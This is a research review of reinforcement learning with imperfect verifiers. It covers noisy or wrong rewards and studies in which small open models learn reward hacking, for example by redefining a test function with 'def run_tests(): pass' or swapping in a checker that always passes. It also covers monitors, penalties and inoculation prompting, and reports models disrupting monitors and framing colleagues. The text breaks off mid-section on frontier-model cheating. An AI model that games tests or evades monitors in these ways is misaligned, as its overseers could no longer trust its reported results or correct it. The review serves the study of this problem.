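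When "Certainly" was rewarded, the model opened with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. But once nearly every rollout earned the reward, there were no differences within groups for the model to learn from, so progress stalled. Qwen kept its ability, solving 90.0% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training. When "python" was rewarded, the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

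Rewarding the same word had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, because that model was more accurate when it wrote code. Egashira and colleagues have a measure for this, which they call conditional advantage. They take all the answers containing a phrase, work out the advantage each would have had with a perfect verifier, and average them:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

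Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing phrase $t$, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage of answer $y_i$ under a perfect verifier. If C is positive, answers with the phrase tend to be better than other answers to the same question.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers and had a C of −0.13. Rewarding it made the model repeat its instructions continually, and accuracy ended at 2%. "To the result" was about as common but had a C of +0.27, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" had a C of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and the model did not pick up the phrase and reached 89%. A false positive therefore does most harm when the behaviour it rewards is already common and usually accompanies wrong answers. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python"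 during training, and the faulty reward had no effect on it.

J would not have predicted the collapse. In the "python" run every correct answer earned its reward, so the false-negative rate was zero and J couldn't fall below zero. J averages over all wrong answers, so it doesn't reflect that a model can earn the full reward every time by writing "python", but can earn it by doing the sums only when it gets them right.

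The verifier's error rate at the start of training is also a poor predictor of the models' final performance. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a clean reward. This is probably because a made-up answer with "python" would earn only 0.5 on average, while a Qwen model that has learned the sums earns about 0.86. The untrained model earns only about 0.2, so the trick would still earn more at the start, but presumably the model learned the sums before it had tried the trick often enough to adopt it. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse and then recovered after about step 100, which fits the idea that the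 outcome depends on which the model learns faster.

Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to get past most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models generally kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers from spring 2026 have seemingly contradictory titles. In the first, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used random noise. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. Each time an exercise came up, they reversed all the test results for its whole group of rollouts with probability $p$. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is $1-2p$ times its noise-free value, or 60% of it at 20% noise.

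The score, roughly the share of tests passed, was 89.0% without noise. It stayed within 1 point of that up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40% noise and above. The title claims more than the data support, because the confidence interval for the change in score at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 exercises.

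The pattern of the noise also mattered. At a noise rate of 10%, where J was 0.8 in both cases, flipping whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, while flipping individual rollouts gave 86.4%. Flipping one rollout changes its rank within the group, so a wrong answer can rank above a correct one. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. A 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising. These were single runs, but the judges' errors are closer to Egashira's systematic errors than to random flips, and Plesner and colleagues say their random-noise results don't cover persistent biases.

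Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had reported even greater tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. The starting score is suspect because Wu and colleagues measured about 66% for the same untrained model without a chat template, so most of the 67-point rise probably came from learning to give readable answers. The experiment shows that this kind of learning survives a lot of noise, but it is much weaker evidence about learning mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

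In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys. They started with the labels that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers and found that many were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They reviewed the set with GPT-5 Pro and a second model as judge, did some manual checks, and removed 16.4% of the labels.

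Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining labels finished 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, about level with a model rewarded for putting anything in a box. The gap between correct and wrong labels was 5 points in the original experiment. Some of the increase may come from differences between the two groups' training runs, but the correct labels hidden among the wrong ones probably helped the original result. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on verified wrong labels still did slightly better than the untrained model, but with several attempts it did up to 6.1 points worse. Performance on new problems therefore didn't collapse despite the negative J, probably partly because each label rewards a specific wrong answer to one question, which doesn't teach the model a general way of being wrong.

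In another run, Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key. Such a key matches right and wrong answers at about the same low rate, so J is close to zero, as it is for a coin flip. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, depending on the test. Evidently, J can't be used to predict how a run without a useful signal will affect accuracy.

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Random flips tend to cancel out over training, but a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question appears, so more training can't average it away. At low noise, though, both groups found small losses. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of about 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong. With half the keys wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was only a little over 3 points, presumably because the model could still learn from the correct half.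 The 9-point loss occurred with no correct keys, a condition more severe than any Plesner's group tested.

Zhu and Kang's most useful result for practitioners is that ordinary human mistakes in training data lowered accuracy. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. In the mathematics runs, five modified algorithms, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, had failed to make up for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang also tried one of the five on BIRD, an algorithm designed for noisy rewards, and it gave no consistent improvement either.

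### Listing trains instead of finding the rule

Egashira's group planted its triggers, but a verifier can also have one by accident. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. In a simple case, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model should write a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models wrote only that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. A checker that tests only whether each train is given the right direction accepts both answers.

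To tell a general rule from a list of train names, the group renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because no train is called train 0 any more. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on closed models.

GPT-5-mini produced 0 such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The group counted 498 across all models, 458 of them from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's Ministral produced none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, though these models differ in many other ways.

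Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of the same base model with the Olmo 3 method, changing only the verifier. With the verifier that checked only directions, the reward began to exceed performance on the renamed puzzles partway through training, and the gap kept growing. With a verifier that renamed the objects before checking, the gap stayed near zero.

GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". The group suggests that training may push models to hide what they are doing. A simpler explanation is that the task asked for a rule, and this was the easiest way to write a list as one.

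### Tests that accept wrong programs

Faulty unit tests are probably the most common source of false positives in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured their effect in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps, with five random seeds. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. He scored both sets of runs with the generated tests.

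The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new exercises they finished 0.20 points behind. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. He then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger tests. About 48% were actually wrong. The rest had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

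The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of false positives among rewarded programs was the same at the end as at the beginning, and it didn't grow when he extended training to 800 steps. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that were really wrong were different from one another. Unlike the word "python" or a list of trains, a bug that slips past three tests on one exercise is no use on the next, so the model had no general trick to learn. (The model also had no way to overwrite the tests, as models in some later experiments did.)

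The null result is weaker evidence than it appears, because both sets of runs improved by only about 2 points on new exercises. The weak tests could have erased most of that gain and still stayed within the 1.5-point margin. Even the upper bound of 0.75 points is consistent with a loss of about a third of the gain.

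## Late 2025 and 2026: reward hacking in small open models

The model in Zhang's experiment could earn undeserved reward only by writing buggy code that still passed a few tests. Other researchers made cheating easier for small open models by letting them change the test or exploit some other flaw in the checker. Developers had already seen far larger models tamper with tests. Experiments on small models can run on a few rented chips, so outsiders can use them to study how the behaviour starts.

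Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a very similar setup with two other models. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, turned the Countdown game into a small coding task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. The table shows what reinforcement learning did when the models had no earlier training on hacks and no instruction to cheat:

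| Study | Models | Loophole | Measure of hacking | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The answer can redefine its own test function | Passes its own tests but fails the real ones | Three seeds | From 0.09% to about 79% |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | The same | Rewrites the test function | Five seeds per model | 99.9% and 78.9% |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Eight models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | The answer can edit the puzzle or its checker | Passes the returned test but doesn't solve the original puzzle | Apparently one per model | Two of eight models learned to hack |
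| EleutherAI | Qwen3-8B and 14B | 26 flawed checkers | Reward from the flawed checker minus reward from a secure one | Many settings, number not given | Little hacking |

### How the models could cheat

In Python, a new definition of a function replaces an earlier one with the same name. The program that Wong and colleagues used loads a function called `run_tests()`, which contains the real tests, then runs the model's answer, then calls `run_tests()`. A correct answer earns 3 points, plus 0.5 for good formatting. But suppose the answer includes these two lines:

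```python
def run_tests():
    pass
```

The call now does nothing and raises no error, so the answer earns the full 3.5 points. The prompt mentions only that a function with this name will evaluate the solution. Wong and colleagues think researchers could easily leave such a gap by accident.

The group also ran every answer against the real tests to measure hacking. A correct answer that redefined the function counted only as an attempted hack. After training, 79% of answers to new problems were hacks and another 14% were attempts, so the model tried to replace the test about 93% of the time. The group varied the function's name in this evaluation, so the model had learned to do more than repeat a fixed string.

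Countdown-Code puts the puzzle's numbers, its target and a blank expression in one file and the checker in another. The model returns both files, and the proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the returned expression. The true reward comes from a separate program that checks the expression against the original numbers and target, which the model can't alter. This reward is exact and takes almost no compute, and Khalifa and colleagues used it only for measurement.

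In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, for example with 83 − 96/6 − 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tried three calculations, got 29, 163 and 175, and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left the expression empty and replaced the checker with one that always returns True. Both earned a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

In djinn, each type of exploit has its own flawed checker. One accepts any program with a particular string in a comment. Another computes the expected output from the same input it gives the submitted program, so the program can replace that input with one that has a known answer. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. EleutherAI warns that its measure also counts genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests miss. It says these made up many of the apparent hacks in the training run it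 shows, so the small amount of hacking it measured is an overestimate.

### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four or five steps at 256 answers per step. Most of its other answers failed, since it solved only about 20% of the training problems. If one of 16 answers to a problem earns 3.5 points and the others earn 0.5, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +3.87, whether it solved the problem or replaced the test. But an empty test function works on all 992 training problems, whereas learning a correct solution helps only with similar ones. In every run Wong and colleagues observed, hacking became dominant after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. In some runs, the model later stopped trying to solve the problems correctly.

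Hacking came sooner in the runs by Wu and Tang, whose models wrote test functions from the first step. For the first ten steps or so, these functions contained real checks, which the models' solutions usually failed. Such answers earned little reward and became less common. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. Then they went back to writing test functions, now with print statements in place of the checks, and these answers soon dominated. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

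Wu and Tang call the early phase "failed hacking", which seems the wrong label, because a test that rejects the model's own wrong solution is a genuine test. The later print statements are a learned hack, but the models probably wrote the early tests out of habit, or because they took the mention of a test function as a request to write one. (The paper describes the prompt as just the problem and a function signature, but it probably also named the test function, since the models could hardly have guessed the name.)

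Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems in between helped the models find the better hack. A simpler explanation is that training favoured rewritten tests that only print as soon as they appeared, because they earned 3.5 points, while rewritten tests with real checks usually earned 0.5.

Wu and Tang also tested whether a shortage of honest reward brings the hacking back. When trained on easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that the shortage caused the return, because the problems and the loophole stayed the same.

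Learning to hack also left Phi-4-mini less able to solve problems legitimately. With the loophole closed, it solved 1.2% of LeetCode test problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, it scored 57.3% and the copy scored 68.2%.

### The effect of cheating examples

When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles.

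The group then added a distillation step before the reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being asked to, and those answers passed the filter. They made up about 1.2% of the final set, or roughly 190 answers.

The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

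To check that the cheating answers were responsible, the group removed them and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other condition. In this model, then, fine-tuning had introduced the hacking and reinforcement learning made it common.

The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, the group fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5, 10 or 20% were cheating examples. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with the 5% set, which contains 100 cheating examples. Its rate had stayed below 20% after training on a set of 15,599 answers that included 190 cheating examples. But the smaller set also gave it far less practice at solving puzzles, which may instead explain the higher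 rate.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can reduce hacking. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, but its rate levelled off at about 19% when it was first fine-tuned on the set with 5% cheating.

Fine-tuning also affected the form of the hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its hack without examples, always changed the target.

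To see whether the behaviour carried over to other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues gave the models HumanEval exercises with up to three visible tests. They used GPT-5-nano to identify solutions that passed by cheating, for example by storing the expected answers. One exercise was to find a number's largest divisor other than the number itself, and its visible tests used 3 and 7. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment explaining that this makes the test pass.

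Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. Because these percentages count only passing solutions, they would also rise if training just made honest solutions less common. But when the group penalized hacking on Countdown-Code, the share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 15% instead of 38%, so at least part of the rise comes from the hacking the model had learned.

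### Does it depend on the model family?

EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning after reinforcement learning had failed to produce much hacking. It trained models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 types. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in under 5%. The two models were equally good at finding new exploits but differed in how readily they used them. EleutherAI suspects that a reluctance to use exploits also explains why Qwen3 models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning.

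In a study at the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-OSS models were more resistant to learning reward hacking than Olmo 3 models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, mainly tests whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. They fine-tuned models on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers describing three ways to defeat a test, then trained them on problems where all three worked. Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters learned to hack with both random seeds, but GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B never did.

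The two results are compatible because EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS on examples of hacking, while Golechha and colleagues gave it only descriptions. The Olmo models also started from checkpoints without assistant training, whereas GPT-OSS had already completed all of OpenAI's assistant training. When Golechha and colleagues put descriptions of the hacks in the prompt instead, both families learned to hack. GPT-OSS is therefore not simply more or less prone to hacking than other models.

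*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also gives its models, Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, knowledge of the hack in prompts or documents. Designs like this can test whether training strengthens a hack the model already knows about, but not whether the model would have found it unaided.

### Did the models misunderstand the task?

The untrained model almost never replaced the test function, which shows that training produced the behaviour. Wong and colleagues argue that this rules out confusion as an explanation, but the trained model could still misunderstand what the function is for. Some of its replacements are functions that a programmer might write in good faith, such as one that checks only the examples given in the problem. A wrong solution that happens to pass those examples counts as a hack.

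The group also tried two prompts that were more explicit, with one run each. One explained that the function raises an error if any test fails, and the hacking rate fell from 79% to about 21%. This suggests that much of the hacking depended on a vague prompt, though a single run could be low by chance. The other warned that writing the function would overwrite the tests, but the model still learned to write it.

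The Countdown-Code prompt is easier to misread. It asks for edited versions of both files and tells the model that it will earn reward only if the test passes. In the example above, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote that the problem might contain an error before it changed the target. It also called 175 the closest it could get to 57, although it had already reached 29. Its edit could be a misunderstanding that training rewarded. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a clearer case of reward hacking, because it wrote that it would override the test to guarantee a pass.

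Clear instructions don't always prevent reward hacking. When Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt, they also told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most of the settings tried, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

Qwen3-4B can also learn to hack rewards on tasks without a test function. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a version of the LeetCode study for ICLR 2026, adds medical conversations in which agreeing with the patient earns part of the reward. A follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), describes a medical task in which half of the patients suggest a wrong diagnosis. The model learned to agree with them, although correct answers would have earned more. However, the reward directly encouraged agreement, so the model had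 much less to discover than in the LeetCode task.

Earlier reinforcement learning might also have taught a model to game checkers. Wu and Tang therefore avoided Qwen3 in their main experiments, because its developers had used reinforcement learning before releasing it. They chose Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which came out before reinforcement learning with automatic checkers was standard. Both hacked about as much as Qwen3-4B or more, so hacking doesn't require a habit learned in earlier training.

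### The same models in different studies

Several models appear in more than one study, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task. This table shows how much three of them hacked after reinforcement learning:

| Model | LeetCode with replaceable tests | Countdown-Code, no fine-tuning | Countdown-Code, after 1.2% cheating examples | djinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79% | did not learn to hack | under 20% | not tested |
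| Qwen3-8B | 75% | did not learn to hack | peak of 80–90% | little |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79% | did not learn to hack | under 20% | not tested |

(The LeetCode figures for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B come from Wu and Tang.)

All three models hacked the LeetCode tests most of the time, but none learned to hack Countdown-Code without examples of cheating, so hacking depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

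One difference is how often the model earns reward by solving problems honestly. Even after training without the loophole, Llama-3.2-3B solved only 6.8% of the LeetCode test problems, while a clean Countdown-Code run ended at about 78%. Wong and colleagues chose hard problems partly so that hacking would appear within a reasonable number of steps. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after switching to problems that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that adding easier problems can reduce hacking. Together with Wu and Tang's limit on correct answers, these results make the scarcity of honestly earned reward the best-supported explanation.

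Models probably also learn a hack more readily when it works on many problems. One replacement function works on every LeetCode problem, so each success makes the next more likely. Djinn has about 29 problems for each type of exploit, and a hack that earns reward on one type usually earns nothing on the others. A model would therefore have to learn to look for flaws in general, which EleutherAI's fine-tuning results suggest Qwen3 doesn't readily do. Qwen3-8B also carried less hacking over to HumanEval than the two Qwen2.5 models did. But nobody has yet run djinn with a single exploit, which would test this explanation directly.

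Whether a model finds a hack also depends on how much it explores. The models that Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned on documents learned to hack only after the researchers increased the number of answers per question and raised the upper clipping limit. Poor exploration may explain some of EleutherAI's null result, but probably not all of it, because EleutherAI also tried many settings.

### Conflicting attempts to repeat the LeetCode result

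Wong and colleagues released their code, and people who have used it report opposite results. A reader, Saxena, ran the version without countermeasures and saw almost no hacking. The discussion moved to email, with no published outcome. On Wong's funding request for computing costs, Michael Clark wrote that he uses the code and that "it replicates", but gave no figures. One user posted a plot of a successful rerun, but some of the answers up to step 70 came from a model that had already learned to hack, so the run doesn't show whether an untrained model finds the loophole by itself.

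If Saxena used the same settings, chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. A rate of 0.09% would produce about 46 hacking attempts over 200 steps, and every run that Wong and colleagues observed ended in hacking. A difference in the training problems is a more plausible explanation. Saxena had earlier reported that the filtered problem files were missing from the repository, and the group later added them. Training on easier problems would probably have reduced hacking, but there is no public record of which problems Saxena used.

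The best evidence that the result is real comes from Wu and Tang, whose Qwen3-4B runs ended with a hacking rate of 79.0%. Their learning rate, number of steps, group size and reward values match those of Wong and colleagues, so the two setups may share code, in which case a flaw in one could affect both.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

Wong and colleagues compared three ways to prevent hacking, with three runs for each version. A penalty subtracts 3 points, equal to the reward for a correct answer, when a monitor flags a hack. Screening leaves flagged answers out of the update. In inoculation prompting, the researchers tell the model during training to exploit the loophole, or just to pass the tests, so that hacking becomes tied to an instruction they later remove.

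When the monitor used the real tests, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Screening works less well because it still reinforces correct answers that come with a fake test, so the model keeps writing fake tests.

Imperfect monitors also helped. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, classified only 80% of answers correctly, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was right only about half the time, though it caught 85 to 95% of hacks. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. At equal monitor accuracy, penalties lowered coding performance by about 2 points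 more than screening did, because they also push the model away from honest answers flagged by mistake. Some monitors also became less accurate during training, possibly because the model was learning to evade them.

One penalty run failed because the penalty was too small. The monitor caught 90% of hacks. A caught hack earned 0.5 points and a missed one 3.5, for an average of 0.8, while an honest failure earned 0.5. If the monitor catches a share $c$ of hacks, a penalty $P$ makes them worth less than an honest failure only if

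$$3.5-cP<0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P>\frac{3}{c}$$

If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the penalty has to be above 3.33 points. Wong and colleagues suggest 4, which would bring the average reward for a hack down to −0.1, but they warn that larger penalties do more damage when the monitor is wrong.

The penalties in Countdown-Code were weaker still. They removed a quarter to three quarters of the reward, so hacking still earned more than failing without hacking. Yet they held hacking by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model could solve most of the puzzles, and a real solution earned the full reward, so the penalty a model needs depends on how often it can solve the task without hacking.

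Wu and Tang reduce the reward for answers whose internal activations resemble those for sentences about taking shortcuts. This lowered Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, compared with 31.6% for a penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5. (The paper describes measuring the activations at the end of the prompt. These would be the same for every answer to a question, so the measurement presumably comes from the answer instead.)

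Inoculation prompting gave mixed results on LeetCode. Once the instruction was removed, models hacked little in some runs and almost all the time in others. A prompt that described the loophole explicitly gave the best protection but also reduced coding performance the most. In Countdown-Code, where the prompt was just as explicit, removing it almost eliminated hacking by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. An explicit description probably makes it easier for the model to associate the hack with the prompt. But researchers can only write one if they already know about the loophole, in which case they could usually close it.

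## Whether findings from small models carry over to large reasoning models

Most of the models that learned to replace tests or edit puzzles had 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained for a few hundred steps. R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps. Whether a result from the small models applies to the large ones depends on which of four claims it is meant to support:

- The failure can happen. One well-checked case proves this for the model that failed. A larger model could fail in the same way if it meets a similar loophole and its other training hasn't removed the tendency.
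- The failure has a particular cause. The same cause has to be at work in the larger model. The best evidence would come from changing that cause in the larger model and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted.
- The failure happens at a certain rate. The prompts, tasks, abilities and scoring all have to be similar, or there has to be a steady trend across model sizes.
- One remedy works better than another. The ranking has to stay the same as models get better at honest work and at avoiding detection.

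Negative results from small models are especially hard to carry over to large ones. EleutherAI stopped studying Qwen3-4B because the model failed to find many kinds of hack. That failure is little evidence of how a model that can find them would behave.

### Does reward hacking spread into wider misbehaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

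In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reinforcement learning could cause emergent misalignment too. They started with a pretrained model and gave it descriptions, either in invented documents or in the prompt, of three ways to defeat a programming test. One creates an object that is treated as equal to anything, another ends the program with a success code before the tests can fail, and the third alters the test report. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where these hacks worked.

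The model learned to hack and then misbehaved consistently on six unrelated evaluations, including through sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Training on the documents alone had not had this effect. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting.

This is good evidence that the spread can happen on a large developer's real training tasks. It is weaker evidence of how often the spread would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers had told the model about the hacks in advance. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment without Anthropic's model and tasks.

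*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used fine-tuning instead. Its training examples were short conversations in which an assistant games the way its work is graded, and many had nothing to do with computers. The fine-tuned models went on to game unfamiliar tasks, and some also misbehaved in other ways. Because the models were imitating written examples, the result doesn't show whether cheating that a model discovers during reinforcement learning would spread the same way.

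### Attempts on open models

Golechha and colleagues repeated Anthropic's experiment with the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, but dropped two of the six evaluations. They dropped one about the model's goals because its judge counted "I do not have goals" as misaligned. They dropped the other because most open models couldn't decode its simple cipher, so they scored zero regardless of how they were inclined to behave. For the other four, they replaced the original judges with Claude Opus 4.6 and a stricter rubric, because the originals had marked gibberish and confusion as misbehaviour.

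These are the results, in percent, for some of the models that learned to hack. "Documents" and "prompt" show how the model had learned about the hacks, and the second column is the group's overall score.

| Model | Overall | Betley's questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
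| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |

Each overall score is the sum of the four results divided by six, so it seems to count the two dropped evaluations as zeros. Dividing by four would make each score 50% higher, raising the first model's from 12.8% to 19.3%. Most of that model's score comes from one evaluation, framing a colleague, which accounts for 65 of its 77 points. Changing only the random seed lowered that result from 65% to 39%.

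The group also trained control models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B's rise over its control was statistically significant. Olmo 7B's rise was less clear, because its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour. The group accidentally ran a version that combined the documents with the prompt. In that version, one Olmo 7B model framed a colleague 71% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B's overall score fell significantly.

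Other researchers have trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from China, on a much wider range of hackable coding tasks without first telling them about the hacks. Both learned to hack, and some of the hacking carried over to new tasks. But their scores on the six evaluations from the Anthropic study stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. Unsuccessful attempts to reproduce the effect are less likely to be published, so it probably looks more reliable than it is.

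The open experiments weakly support the claim that reward hacking can spread in models other than Anthropic's, but we can't use them to predict a rate. Among models trained on the documents, Olmo 7B scored higher than Olmo 32B, but with the prompt it scored lower. If the effect of size changes direction within one family, we can't extrapolate it to a model many times larger.

The cause is also unsettled. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, so some of the effect may come from reading about cheating. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may go from seeing itself as doing bad things to seeing itself as bad, and that open models may do this less because they have a weaker sense of who they are. They also suspect that three hacks are too easy to memorize, and that more varied ones would cause more spread. Varied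 hacks caused almost no spread in Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B, which counts against this explanation, but those experiments also left out the documents.

Inoculation prompting worked at Anthropic but gave no clear benefit on Olmo 7B. Across six versions of the prompt, the models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague. In a reply to a reader, the Golechha group agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. Because the Olmo models rarely misbehaved, no remedy could have shown a large benefit, so this null result gives little reason to doubt Anthropic's finding.

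### How frontier models cheated in 2026

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into reward hacking when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

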